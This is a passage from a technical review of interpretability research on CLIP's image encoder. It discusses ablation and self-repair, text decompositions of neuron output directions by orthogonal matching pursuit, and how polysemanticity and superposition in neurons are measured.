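In both columns, CLIP still classifies the photograph correctly after the encoder runs again and gets it wrong after the edit, so the two accuracies in the paper can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. With a backup, the second-order effect correctly measures what layer 9 contributes in normal operation, and the indirect effect understates it. With a counterweight, layer 9's net contribution is only 3, so the second-order effect of 10 overstates how much the model relies on it.

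Another, smaller difference between the tests is that the second-order edit replaces each effect with a constant, but averaging a neuron's activations doesn't quite do that. Later heads still attend to different tokens in different images, so if the neuron's average on the class token differs from its average on the patches, some image-specific effect remains and may preserve a little accuracy.

### What happens in language models

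Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the score that the model's original answer had lost.

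Part of this was a later attention layer increasing its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally push down the favoured answer and push less when support for it weakens. Their 2023 work therefore already described both mechanisms, which they also distinguished in a toy model as "self-repair" and "erasure". Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues ruled this out because their model was trained without it.

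Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on general text. Later components compensated for the loss of many of the heads. This self-repair varied greatly between words, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They found small groups of neurons that normally counteract a head and did so less when it was ablated, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

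Rushing and Nanda find that removing a head often shrinks the final vector, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. They estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. This rescaling is unlikely to explain much of the gap in CLIP, because the final normalisation multiplies the whole class token by one number. That leaves the ranking of the classes almost unchanged (a fixed bias term doesn't scale with the rest), and zero-shot accuracy depends only on the ranking. Normalisation inside the later layers could still contribute.

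In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation and involves no actual repair. They claim that the components that seem to compensate for the ablated one were already opposing it before the ablation.

They tested this by varying the size of the intervention. Four language models judged statements as true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons gradually from their normal values (a dose of 1), through the midpoint between the two statements (0), to the partner statement's values (−1), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each dose. A backup that waits for a failure should stay flat and then switch on. A counterweight should respond in proportion from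 the start:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here E is component r's contribution to the verdict, λ is the dose, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. A negative slope γ means the component opposes the signal whenever the signal is present.

Of 81 components downstream of the key neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The size of the slope correlated with how closely a component's input weights matched what the key neurons write, which suggests that the opposition is built into the network rather than a reaction to the experiment. In GPT-2 Small, an older model in which researchers first described "backup" heads, seven of the ten testable heads followed the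 law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but it doesn't rule out genuine backups. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit. The 81 components all promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would look fairly straight. They also studied only one task, and only in language models.

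If CLIP works the same way, part of the 22.7-point gap exists because the second-order edit doesn't remove the later components that offset layer 9. To test this, a researcher could average layer 9's activations while holding every later attention weight, neuron activation and normalisation statistic at its recorded value, then release them one group at a time. If later neurons are responsible, accuracy should jump when they are released. Their recorded contributions in the intact model would show whether they were already opposing layer 9. Rushing and Nanda similarly divided the response to a missing head among later heads, later MLP layers and the final normalisation.

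### Size controls and single neurons

Any large enough change to a network's vectors will cause mistakes, whatever information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, November 2026) controls for this in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that mix attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence in a different way. The researchers replaced a block's output with its average, then repeated the test with a change of exactly the same size whose entries they had shuffled. If the shuffled change does as much damage, the damage is little evidence of what the block had computed.

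In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled changes did about as much damage as the real ones. Removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29. A standard ablation study would have ranked that block first, even though the drop mostly reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

Kousar and Zia also tested DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer whose design is much closer to CLIP's image encoder, and it behaved very differently. They scored how far real and shuffled damage differed on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the differences are as large as the damage itself. DeiT-Small scored 0.91, compared with 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision. However, the real change did more damage in some cases and the shuffled change did more in others. In DeiT-Small's layer 0, the shuffled change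 caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real one caused a drop of only 1.4.

Gandelsman and colleagues don't report a shuffled control for CLIP. The DeiT result and the one-direction test, which alters every effect in the layer and does almost no harm, both make it unlikely that layer 9's loss is due only to the size of the change. But DeiT-Small isn't CLIP, and Kousar and Zia ablated attention blocks inside the network, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues edited the output. Shuffling the entries of layer 9's total deviation from its average before subtracting it would test whether size alone explains the loss, and would take little compute.

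The MambaVision study gives clearer support for ablating many components together. Removing all the attention blocks of the smallest model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing them one by one. The ratio was only 2.5 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' perturbations aligned with each other. Removing the blocks one at a time missed most of their combined effect, and ablating CLIP's redundant neurons one at a time would have the same problem.

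The whole-layer result can't be divided among the neurons, because the second-order edit depends only on the layer's total. If two neurons had huge effects that cancelled on every image, the ablated accuracy would be the same as if neither existed. Replacing the 3,072 neurons with different units that add up to the same total would also leave the accuracy at 29.6%. The result is therefore evidence that layer 9's output matters, but not that individual neurons are the right parts to study.

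The tests of selectivity and of single directions depend on how the layer divides into neurons, since each neuron has its own top images and main direction. But they score all 3,072 neurons together, so accuracy might barely change if a hundred of them had broad effects, or effects that no single direction could describe. Reporting the variance explained for each neuron would show which ones a single direction describes well.

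## Describing a neuron's effect with a few texts

The main direction of a neuron in ViT-B/32 is a list of 512 numbers, which don't reveal the neuron's contribution to a person reading them. But the direction lies in the joint image-text space, so it can be compared with texts. If the neuron adds x times its main direction r to an image embedding, the score of a text with unit-length embedding t changes by x times the dot product of r and t. For example, if r has a large dot product with the embedding of "snowy", the neuron makes the image match that word better when x is positive.

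The simplest description of r would be a list of the texts with the highest cosine similarity to it. Gentile and colleagues tried this on CLIP's attention heads, using the directions in which each head's OV matrix writes most strongly. The lists were coherent but covered only a narrow part of each direction, and longer lists hardly helped. The pool of texts may also lack an exact match. If a direction stands for a red apple and the pool contains only "red" and "apple", the closest text misses half of the meaning.

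Gandelsman and colleagues instead approximate r by a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r \approx \hat r = \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, t_j$$

In this sparse text decomposition, at most m of the weights γ are nonzero, where m is small compared with the size of the pool. Bu and Gandelsman later gave text labels to neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet too.

Describing a neuron's effect as a sum of a few texts only makes sense if CLIP's embeddings behave roughly like sums of concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested this by placing two photographs in opposite corners of a blank image. They fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two photographs' embeddings. For ImageNet photographs, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even split, and the fitted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76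 with the real embedding. This supports treating embeddings as sums reasonably well, though the remaining error is sizeable.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

A pool of 30,000 words contains about 34 quadrillion different sets of four, so nobody can try them all. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that picks one text at a time:

1. Start with no texts and set the residual, the part of r still unexplained, equal to r.
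2. Find the text whose embedding has the largest dot product with the residual, ignoring the sign, and add it to the set.
3. Refit the weights of all the texts in the set together, so that their sum comes as close as possible to r.
4. Subtract that sum from r to get the new residual, and return to step 2 until the set has m texts.

Suppose the joint space had only two dimensions and r were (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the pool held two texts, "yacht" at (1, 0) and "cabriolet" at (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with r is 0.8 for "yacht" and 0.96 for "cabriolet", so the algorithm picks "cabriolet" and gives it a weight of 0.96, which leaves a residual of (0.224, −0.168).

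The algorithm picks "yacht" next, with a dot product of 0.224. It then refits both weights to 0.75 for "cabriolet" and 0.35 for "yacht", which makes the sum exactly (0.8, 0.6). Keeping the old weight for "cabriolet" and adding 0.224 of "yacht" would give (0.8, 0.768), which overshoots the second coordinate. The refit also leaves the residual perpendicular to every text already in the set, so the algorithm never picks the same text twice. The "orthogonal" in the algorithm's name refers to this perpendicular residual.

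The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice, so a different set of the same size may fit better. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used another greedy procedure to label attention heads. It found the text whose direction captured the most variation in a head's output between images, removed that direction from the outputs and the remaining texts, and repeated. A head's output can vary in dozens of directions, so labeling a head requires a procedure that works on many outputs at once. For a neuron, the single-direction finding means there is only one vector to describe.

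### Rebuilding a layer from text

The 2024 experiments use three pools of texts. The first contains the 10,000 most common English words, and the second contains the 30,000 most common. For the third, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 to list, for each ImageNet class, 40 characteristics that hold for almost all images of the class, without naming the class. After they removed duplicates, about 28,000 short image descriptions remained.

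They decomposed the main direction r of every neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 into m texts, with m set to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. Then they replaced r with its text version in the single-direction approximation, for all 3,072 neurons at once, and measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Full descriptions did better than single words when m was small, but the difference disappeared as m grew.

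A good score with 128 texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because 128 vectors can approximate many directions in a 512-dimensional space even if they are meaningless. As a rough check, we can replace the texts with 30,000 random directions, select the ones that align best with r, and fit their weights by least squares. The table shows the share of r's squared length that this fit would capture, next to the share for random directions chosen without regard to r.

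| Number of random directions | Picked blindly | Best aligned of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 32 | 6% | 46% |
| 128 | 25% | 77% |

Along r's own direction, a least-squares fit keeps a fraction of r equal to the captured share. The rest of the fitted vector points in a different direction for each neuron, so much of it could cancel when the 3,072 neurons are summed. A layer rebuilt from 128 random directions per neuron would therefore keep about three-quarters of each neuron's effect along its main direction, and accuracy might well be close to the original.

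The obvious control is to run the experiment with random directions in place of the text pool. If accuracy rose just as quickly with m, the published curve would reflect the flexibility of the fit rather than anything specific to text. A second control would give each neuron a random set of real texts and refit the weights, to test whether the algorithm's choice of texts matters. A third would decompose random targets using the real pool, to see how often a meaningless direction gets a plausible-looking list of words. Gandelsman and colleagues report none of these controls. The table can't replace the experiment because text embeddings aren't spread out like random directions.

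The results for small sets are more convincing. The pool of descriptions and the larger pool of words are almost the same size, so the descriptions' advantage in small sets probably comes from their content. However, the accuracy test favors the descriptions, because ChatGPT wrote them about the same classes that the test uses.

Accuracy can also recover while the vectors still differ. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed whole image embeddings into words, and the rebuilt embeddings nearly matched CLIP's zero-shot accuracy although their cosine similarity to the originals stayed low. They suggest that the missing part isn't semantic. For neurons, the cosine similarity between r and its text version would be easy to report at each set size. Four texts should at least beat the similarity of about 0.34 that four well-chosen random directions would reach.

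Gentile and colleagues report cosine similarities for attention heads in ViT-L/14. None of their methods reproduced every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts. The fit was best with the largest of four concept pools, which had 1.35 million entries compared with 3,498 in the smallest. They attribute this to the larger pool's finer shades of meaning, but a larger pool would improve the fit even if its entries were random, because more candidates produce more chance alignments.

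### The published descriptions

Gandelsman and colleagues print the top four texts from each neuron's 128, along with the signs of their weights. These are the four neurons in the main paper, with the longer descriptions trimmed:

| Neuron (layer 9) | Top image descriptions | Top common words |
|---|---|---|
| #4 | + falling snowflakes; + person in extreme weather; − bucket on a construction site; + holiday service | + snowy; + frost; + closings; + advent |
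| #391 | + traditional wooden sled; + wooden cutting board; + beach accessories; − syringe and surgical mask | + woodworking; − swelling; + cedar; + heirloom |
| #2137 | + lime garnish; + candies in glass containers; − lifeboat equipment; + melting popsicle | + refreshments; + gelatin; + sour; + cosmopolitan |
| #2914 | + stretch limousine; + pinstriped suit; + caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand; + a Bullmastiff's neck folds | + motorhome; + yacht; + cirrus; + cabriolet |

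Neuron #4 is clearly about winter, and even "closings" fits if it refers to schools shut by snow. Both lists for #391 include entries related to wood, and both lists for #2137 include sweets and drinks. Other entries are hard to explain, such as the construction bucket for the winter neuron and the Bullmastiff's neck listed with limousines.

The appendix has four more neurons, some of which are harder to interpret. The top words for #2002 are "genres" (with a minus sign), "governance", "gravel" and "conserve", while its top descriptions include a train yard and rescue equipment. It isn't clear from these what the neuron does. The paper doesn't explain how the eight neurons were selected, so we can't tell from them what share of the layer's neurons have readable descriptions.

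The odd entries may be a necessary part of the sum. After the first few picks, the algorithm chooses texts that reduce the remaining error, and a text can do that without being clearly related to the neuron. Gentile and colleagues found a similar problem in attention heads. A variant of matching pursuit that allows only positive weights reconstructed directions well but often chose unrelated concepts, even in sets of only five. Their own algorithm adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the texts already in the set. This produces more coherent lists, such as "late december", "winterwear" and "winter buds" for one direction. But if a neuron really does push the embedding toward both boats and cars, the bonus could keep one of the two off the list.

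### Plus and minus signs

A principal component is a line, which r and −r describe equally well. Flipping r reverses every weight in the decomposition, so the overall sign of a list is arbitrary unless the researcher fixes it. Until then, a plus doesn't reliably mean "writes toward", or a minus "writes away from".

Neuron #974 seems to be an example of this. In its word list, "runners" and "races" are positive and "dolphin" is negative. The signs are reversed in its image descriptions, where a photograph taken during a race and a running dog are negative and a hammerhead shark is positive. Both lists contrast racing with sea animals, so the most likely explanation is that r came out with opposite signs in the two runs.

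A neuron's activations are almost never strongly negative, so its largest effects should tend to point the same way along r. An easy way to give a plus a consistent meaning would be to choose the sign that makes x positive on the images where those effects occur.

Even then, a negative weight wouldn't always mean "away from". If the target for the two invented texts were (0.96, −0.28), the algorithm would pick "yacht" first and then "cabriolet", with refitted weights of 1.17 and −0.35. But the dot product of "cabriolet" with the target is +0.35, so a neuron with this main direction would raise the score of "cabriolet". The negative weight only corrects for the slight difference in direction between "yacht" and the target. Printing each text's dot product with r next to its weight would show which texts the neuron promotes.

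Bhalla and colleagues avoid negative weights. They argue that most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite, and they find that even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Using only positive weights creates a different problem, because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate cones of the joint space. Bhalla and colleagues therefore first subtract the average image embedding from images and the average text embedding from texts. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe subtracting an average from their texts, so some of their negative weights may only cancel what all text embeddings have in common.

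### Finding concepts in a single image

If the descriptions are right, combining those of the neurons active on an image should reveal what is in it. Gandelsman and colleagues try this with layer 9 and the common words. They apply the 98th-percentile rule to find the active neurons, and then score each word j on image I:

$$\text{score}_j(I) = \sum_{n\ \text{active}} \gamma_j^{\,n}\; \lVert \phi^{\,n}(I) \rVert$$

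Between 29 and 59 neurons were active on each image shown, and the ten highest-scoring words related to the image's objects and setting. This is encouraging because the score is calculated only from the neurons' word lists and the lengths of their effects, without comparing the image embedding directly with any word.

The researchers were surprised that the top word for each image came from the lists of only one or two active neurons. They had argued that many neurons encode the same concept, so the same word might be expected in many lists. Synonyms could explain the result if, for example, one neuron's list has "yacht" where another's has "boat".

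The test uses a handful of images and has no score, so it can't show how often the method works. The formula also inherits the sign problem. Flipping r reverses the weight γ but leaves the length of the effect unchanged, so a word that should count in favour would count against. Gandelsman and colleagues mention the alternative of decomposing the image embedding itself, as Bhalla and colleagues do, but don't compare it with their method. That would be a fair comparison, and word lists from randomly picked neurons would be another useful baseline.

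### What a neuron writes and what activates it

A second-order description concerns what a neuron writes to the embedding. Most other methods describe what activates a neuron, usually by looking for a concept shared by the images that activate it most. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these approaches output-centric and input-centric, and place the second-order method in the first group. They object to the input-centric approach because a neuron can respond strongly to a concept without pushing the model's output toward it. The difference matters most when the model gets an image wrong. If a neuron responds to snow but writes toward "wolf", knowing what it writes might explain why CLIP mistakes a husky for a wolf, whereas the label "snow" alone would not.

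On their project page, Gandelsman and colleagues also claim that the concepts "correctly track which inputs activate a given neuron". Their evidence is that the images with the largest second-order effects match the descriptions. This doesn't quite test the claim, because they rank images by effect, not activation. However, they computed the directions on training images and took the ranked images from the validation set, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity.

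A more general weakness of judging a description by top images alone is that this doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to dogs and cats. Its top images all show pets, which are also animals, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" even though the neuron ignores bears and flamingos.

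Eighteen scoring methods were put through two sanity checks. One check randomly deletes half of the images labelled with the correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. The other doubles the labelled set by adding random images, which makes the concept too broad. A useful score should fall in both checks. The share of top images that fit the label never fell when the concept became too broad. The correlation between label and activation fell for more than 99% of neurons in both checks. Only five methods passed, including correlation and cosine similarity. Correlation was also the best at picking out the right label for neurons with known functions.

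These checks concern input-centric explanations, but the same reasoning applies to the second-order effect. For neuron #4, a researcher could label several thousand photographs as snowy or not and correlate the labels with x, the neuron's signed coefficient. The top images alone can't show whether the neuron has little effect on most snowy photographs. The choice of score matters here because large effects are rare, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that weak scores fail mainly on rare concepts.

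One popular score that failed is AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AUC can overrate a label. In its method, a language model proposes labels for a neuron, an image generator illustrates them, and the neuron's responses guide the next proposals. For neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the resulting labels had an average AUC of 0.97, but the average correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each image fitted the label was only about 0.08. A second model estimated that fit, and its errors may have lowered the correlation.

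Zaigrajew and colleagues also find that a fixed list of candidate labels is a limitation. On average, about a quarter of the concepts their method found were new. One neuron first labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting. Matching pursuit can partly compensate for a missing word by combining others, but the reader then has to guess the concept from the combination.

A neuron's description should also stay much the same when it is based on different images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this by bootstrapping. They label the neuron 100 times, each time on a new set of images drawn from the original set with repeats allowed. They then report a set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, rather than the single best label. On a ResNet-50, an older method that compares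 activation maps with labelled image regions gave fairly stable, concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match images with words, gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance that such a set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is in the pool and beats every other label by a clear margin. Either assumption could fail for a neuron that mixes several concepts, or for a pool of 30,000 words with many near-synonyms.

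Second-order descriptions could be even less stable than single labels. A slightly different sample of images would change r a little, which might replace an early pick with a synonym. That could change the later picks too, because each depends on the residual left by the earlier ones. Gandelsman and colleagues report no resampling test for the texts, but comparing the lists from their two kinds of pool is a rough substitute. The lists for #4 share a winter theme across pools, while those for #2002 have little in common.

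## What the most affected images show about mixed concepts

The published texts for a neuron describe what it adds to the image embedding, but not which photographs it affects. To find those, Gandelsman and colleagues ranked about 5,000 photographs, a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, by the length of each neuron's second-order effect, with a separate ranking for each neuron. They print the highest-ranked photographs for the same eight layer 9 neurons. For the four neurons in the main paper, they show the top 10 and then the top 50.

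The top 10 images mostly match the texts, but they also show some mixing of concepts. The paper gives the example of a neuron with large effects on both cars and boats. This fits neuron #2914, whose leading words include "yacht" and "cabriolet". The mixing is more obvious in the top 50 images, which also include concepts absent from the four printed texts, though the other 124 texts in the description might cover them.

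Some of the extra variety comes from the size of the sample. If the 5,000 photographs are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are five per class. For a neuron that responded only to lighthouses, about five of the most affected images would show lighthouses, and the rest would be whatever came next, however small the effect. A dog neuron wouldn't have this problem, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds. A shortage of cars probably doesn't explain the boats in the top 10, since convertibles and limousines alone would supply about ten photographs.

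Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that images selected by a high threshold tend to lie just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of them and change what the unit seems to represent. They measured this instability in a two-dimensional toy model, so its size in CLIP is unknown.

The ranking also doesn't account for direction, so two photographs can rank equally high even if the neuron pushes their embeddings in different directions. This could happen often in layer 9, where a single direction explains only about half of the variance. Showing how closely each photograph's effect aligns with the main direction would reveal whether the neuron pushes the embeddings of cars and boats the same way.

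### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. Neither neuron represents just one colour, since the first is positive for red and negative for green and blue, and the second is positive for green and negative for blue.

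To check for red, one can take the dot product of the layer's vector with red's direction. The result is 1 for pure red and −0.5 for pure green or pure blue, so a threshold at zero removes the negative values. But all three colours at full strength add up to (0, 0), the same vector as no colour. Superposition therefore works best when only a few of the possible concepts are present at once.

CLIP plausibly meets this condition. A photograph shows a handful of the many thousands of things that captions mention, and the residual stream in ViT-B/32 has only 768 dimensions to represent them all. There is also direct evidence of superposition in very small networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) with showing that it occurs in at least some situations.

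The cars and boats fit this explanation but don't test it, because superposition is a claim about a whole layer, and a layer with more dimensions than concepts could still spread each concept over several neurons. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) notes that polysemantic neurons can also arise from training noise or from a penalty that keeps activations sparse, even when the network has enough capacity.

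### Are cars and boats really two concepts?

Neuron #2914 may stand for two unrelated concepts. If so, it should have large effects on photographs of ordinary hatchbacks and rowing boats, and small effects on photographs of trains and handbags.

The neuron might instead stand for one broader concept. "Luxury" fits the texts better than "vehicle", since they also include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. A luxury neuron should respond to expensive watches and hotel lobbies, but only weakly to most rowing boats.

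The text list also has a geometric explanation. If the embeddings of "yacht" and "cabriolet" lie close together in the joint image-text space, a direction that points toward one also points partly toward the other. If their cosine similarity were 0.6, a neuron that wrote only in the direction of "yacht" would raise the score of "cabriolet" by 60% as much as the score of "yacht". A reader who saw both words in the list could then wrongly conclude that the neuron writes two separate concepts.

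This can't explain the photographs, though. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked them by the length of the effect, which doesn't depend on any text, and both cars and boats came near the top. So the mixing isn't just a product of how the algorithm picks words.

The images don't show whether the neuron represents luxury or two separate concepts. ImageNet sorts vehicles by type, not price, so a proper test would need cheap and expensive examples of each type, along with luxury goods that aren't vehicles. Gandelsman and colleagues report no such test. The answer may hardly matter for their attempts to mislead CLIP, because a boat could raise the score of a car label either way.

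### What a count would need

According to the paper's abstract, each neuron corresponds to "multiple, often unrelated, concepts". The evidence is a set of chosen examples from one layer, and one of them, #4, seems to represent mostly one concept, winter. The paper doesn't report what share of neurons are mixed, and these examples can't establish it. Even if the researchers had picked eight neurons at random and found them all mixed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of mixed neurons in the layer would extend down to 63%.

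Counting the neurons that mix concepts would require a random sample of neurons and enough photographs of each concept to fill the lists of most affected images. Raters or a program would also need a rule for deciding when two groups of images show different concepts. Setting that rule is the hardest part, because almost any two things share some broader category.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measuring polysemanticity by embedding a neuron's top examples, splitting them into two clusters, and scoring how far the clusters point in different directions. The algorithm has to return two clusters even if every picture shows the same dog, so the share of neurons counted as polysemantic depends on the cutoff someone chooses for the score.

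*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language instead. It collects 15 image patches for each channel of a network and has GPT-4o describe each patch with three short terms, giving priority to what the patches have in common. It then merges synonyms and calculates the entropy of the resulting distribution, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is higher when the terms are more varied.

By this method, channels in a ResNet-152 mix 13 concepts on average. The terms cover colour, texture and shape as well as objects, so the concepts in one channel can be closely related. One channel scored 0.81 with terms that included "shark", "water" and "blue", which could all describe a single underwater scene. When people judged which channel in each of 300 pairs was more polysemantic, their choices matched the score in 75% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

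### The multimodal neurons of 2021

A count exists for CLIP, but it is for a different architecture and covers what activates the neurons instead of what they write. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet image encoders, mainly RN50x4. It examined the images that most activated each neuron, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when shown as pictures.

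CLIP models became known for neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to photographs of the costumed hero, comic drawings and the written word "spider". OpenAI calls such neurons "multi-faceted" because they respond to distinct cases that share an abstract theme.

A multimodal neuron is therefore not necessarily polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also measures activations, and reports that some neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images as well as text, respond to both image and text tokens. These neurons usually respond to the same concept in both, such as doughnuts in the picture and the word for them.

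*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classifies 76% of a sample of 50 neurons as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% as uninterpretable. With so small a sample, the true polysemantic share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%, which is still far below the later paper's claim that "each neuron" is polysemantic. The two papers studied different models, and the earlier one looked at what activates a neuron while the later one looked at how the neuron affects the output. The definition of "polysemantic" probably matters too. Spiders and a man in a spider costume could count as two concepts, but Goh and colleagues treat them as one theme.

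Goh and colleagues also looked beyond the top images, labelling about 650 that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people close to him, such as Mike Pence. A graded pattern like this suggests one concept with associations, whereas two separate peaks would suggest that different concepts share the neuron. Labelling images across the range of second-order effects would help determine which is true of neuron #2914.

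### Newer measurements

Gupta and Kumar's polysemanticity index is an attempt to score such mixing automatically and compare it with chance. They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP wasn't the model under study, but they used its image encoder to embed image patches and its text encoder to find names for groups of them. For each channel they took the 50 patches that activated it most and divided them into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores, each adjusted so that 0.5 means chance level:

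$$\text{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

S measures how well separated the clusters are, Q how well they match the images' class labels, and D how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. A channel at chance level on all three would score 0.125 on the index. The index distinguished real channels in the last stage from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987.

To calibrate S, Gupta and Kumar simulate chance by rotating all the patch embeddings together. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated patches should form the same clusters, and S should come out near 0.5 for every channel. Yet they report that S alone separates real channels from chance with an AUC of 1. The published procedure can't support that result, though their code may do something different.

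The formula for D doesn't compare the names of different clusters either, so two clusters of dogs could both score well. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking.

In an experiment with ten high-scoring channels, replacing a channel's most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised its activation, but replacing it with one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. This raises another doubt, because both replacements came from the channel's top 50 patches, and a channel that responds to two concepts should have responded strongly to either.

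The index and Yu and colleagues' entropy score give different results for where mixing is greatest. Gupta and Kumar find more mixing in the last stage of their ResNet than in the third, while Yu and colleagues find a peak in the third stage and less in the last. The networks differ, but the results more likely differ because the scores measure different things.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, tested CLIP itself, using ViT-L/14. They made 500 images of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and position, and recorded what activated each unit. Their units are the 1,024 numbers that each MLP block outputs, not the hidden neurons that have second-order effects. Each output number is a sum over all the block's hidden neurons, so we would expect some mixing of concepts even if every hidden neuron responded to only one.

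The researchers looked for selective units by counting the features in each unit's top 30 images and choosing the units with the lowest entropy. Some of these units responded to several features. For example, one in layer 16 responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink. The researchers take this as proof of superposition.

The selection favours units tuned to several features at once. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position. In images with one object, a unit that responded only to pink circles in the centre would have an entropy of 1.10 (using natural logarithms). A unit that responded to circles of any colour in any position would look less selective, with an entropy of about 2.23. Responding to a combination is also different from responding to unrelated things separately. The study shows that some units in CLIP respond to more than one simple feature, but it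 doesn't report what proportion do, and 16 features are too few to show that a layer with 1,024 dimensions has too few to give each feature its own.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) try to separate the concepts instead of scoring the mixture. For the inputs that activate a unit most, they record how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different earlier units, the contributions form separate clusters, and the method creates a subunit for each cluster. Their main tests use DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained on images without captions.

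Suppose a unit has incoming weights of (2, 1, 1), and that dogs mainly use the first input and violins the second. The method could give the dog subunit weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit weights of (0, 1, 0.5). For inputs of (3, 0, 1), the original unit computes 7, while the subunits compute 6.5 and 0.5. The subunits' outputs always add up to the original value because their weights add up to the original weights. Classification accuracy therefore stayed at 84.3%. The sparse autoencoders in the comparison, which learn an approximate set of features, mostly lost between one and seven points.

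The subunits' top images were also much more alike. A coherence score based on the similarity of DINOv2's own representations rose from 36.2 to 64.9. Splitting the weights at random did substantially worse, so the gain isn't simply due to having more units.

In one setting, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units (88%) into multiple clusters each. The units are MLP outputs, as in the ViT-L/14 study. The 88% is not a polysemanticity rate, because the clusters reflect different routes to an activation, and dog faces and dog legs could activate the same unit by different routes.

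The method divides a unit by what activates it and doesn't change its outgoing weights. Splitting neuron #2914 this way would leave the car part and the boat part with the same write vector, so both would push the embedding along the same line through any given head. Bu and Gandelsman instead divide neurons by attention head, which separates what they write, but they still find several concepts in some neuron-head pairs.

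## Splitting each neuron's effect by attention head in CLIP-ResNet

Bu and Gandelsman worked with the CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older type of network built from convolutions. CLIP-ResNet has a single attention layer, at the end, which makes most of the network harder to decompose than a vision transformer but the last step much simpler.

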